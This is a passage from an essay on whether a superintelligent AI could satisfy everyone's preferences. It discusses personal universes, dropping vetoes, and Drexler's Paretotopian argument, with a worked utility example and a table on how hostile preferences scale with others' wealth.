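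Bob would also reject personal universes, because they all depend on an AI that lets Dave live comfortably in his own. Intef and Ahmose could each have a perfect copy of their favourite temple in theirs, but both want the original stones.

Separate worlds don't even guarantee that people are safe from each other. Cederborg makes this point about similar proposals that put a protective boundary around each person. Someone who hates Dave could create minds that Dave would care about, such as copies of his children, and hurt them inside his own world. Dave might never find out, but he would still be worse off by his own preferences. Preventing this would require rules about what people may do in their own worlds, and everyone would have to agree on those rules.

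*Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* considers the possibility that developers give up on vetoes. Everyone would get a share of the available resources, and the developers would accept that a small percentage of people would use theirs in ways others find repugnant. This avoids the deadlock, because nobody can stop the rest from using their shares, but it also abandons Davidad's guarantee. If one person fills his share with suffering creatures, somebody who cares about them may think a world without the AI would have been better.

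### Enough for everybody

The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful. He uses "Paretotopian" to describe futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present, and argues that AI could make them possible by producing enormous wealth. The gains from cooperating would then be so large that fighting over shares would hardly be worthwhile.

Suppose two countries have 50 units of resources each, and each country's utility is the natural logarithm of its resources. Without growth, taking everything from the other country would raise a country's utility by 0.69. If AI multiplies all resources by a thousand, an equal share raises a country's utility by 6.91, and taking everything raises it by 7.60. Suppose a country could fight for a 90% chance of getting everything, with a 10% chance of staying at 50 units. Fighting would raise its expected utility by only 6.84, so the country does better by sharing.

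The countries in this example care only about their own outcomes. Hostile people need to receive more as everyone else gains more, and how quickly that amount rises matters. The table shows how many units one hostile man would have to receive to be no worse off.

| His hostility | Others gain 10 | Others gain 100 | Others gain 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 50 units | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Constant spite weight of 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
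| Constant resentment, but diminishing returns from his own goods | 1.7 | about 22,000 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| Lexical | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Drexler's argument works well for the man who wants a fixed amount of compensation. He might agree to leave heretics in peace for 50 units, however well they live. That is more than the heretics' whole gain if they gain 10 units, but a trivial share of it if they gain a billion.

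If his spite weight is 1, he needs half of all gains at any level of wealth. Other people can still become very rich, because half of an enormous gain is a lot. But growth doesn't help if there are two such men who resent each other, like the two fanatics with the cakes.

The third man has the preferences from the earlier example of diminishing returns. He starts with one unit and puts a weight of 0.1 on everyone else's total gain. Abundance makes it harder to get his agreement. Even if he received one unit for each of a septillion stars, he would object once the rest of humanity gained more than about 550 units in total.

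Bob's objection doesn't depend on how much anyone has. Any wealth the AI offered him would come from the ruler he refuses to accept, and a larger offer wouldn't make that ruler any more ethical in his eyes.
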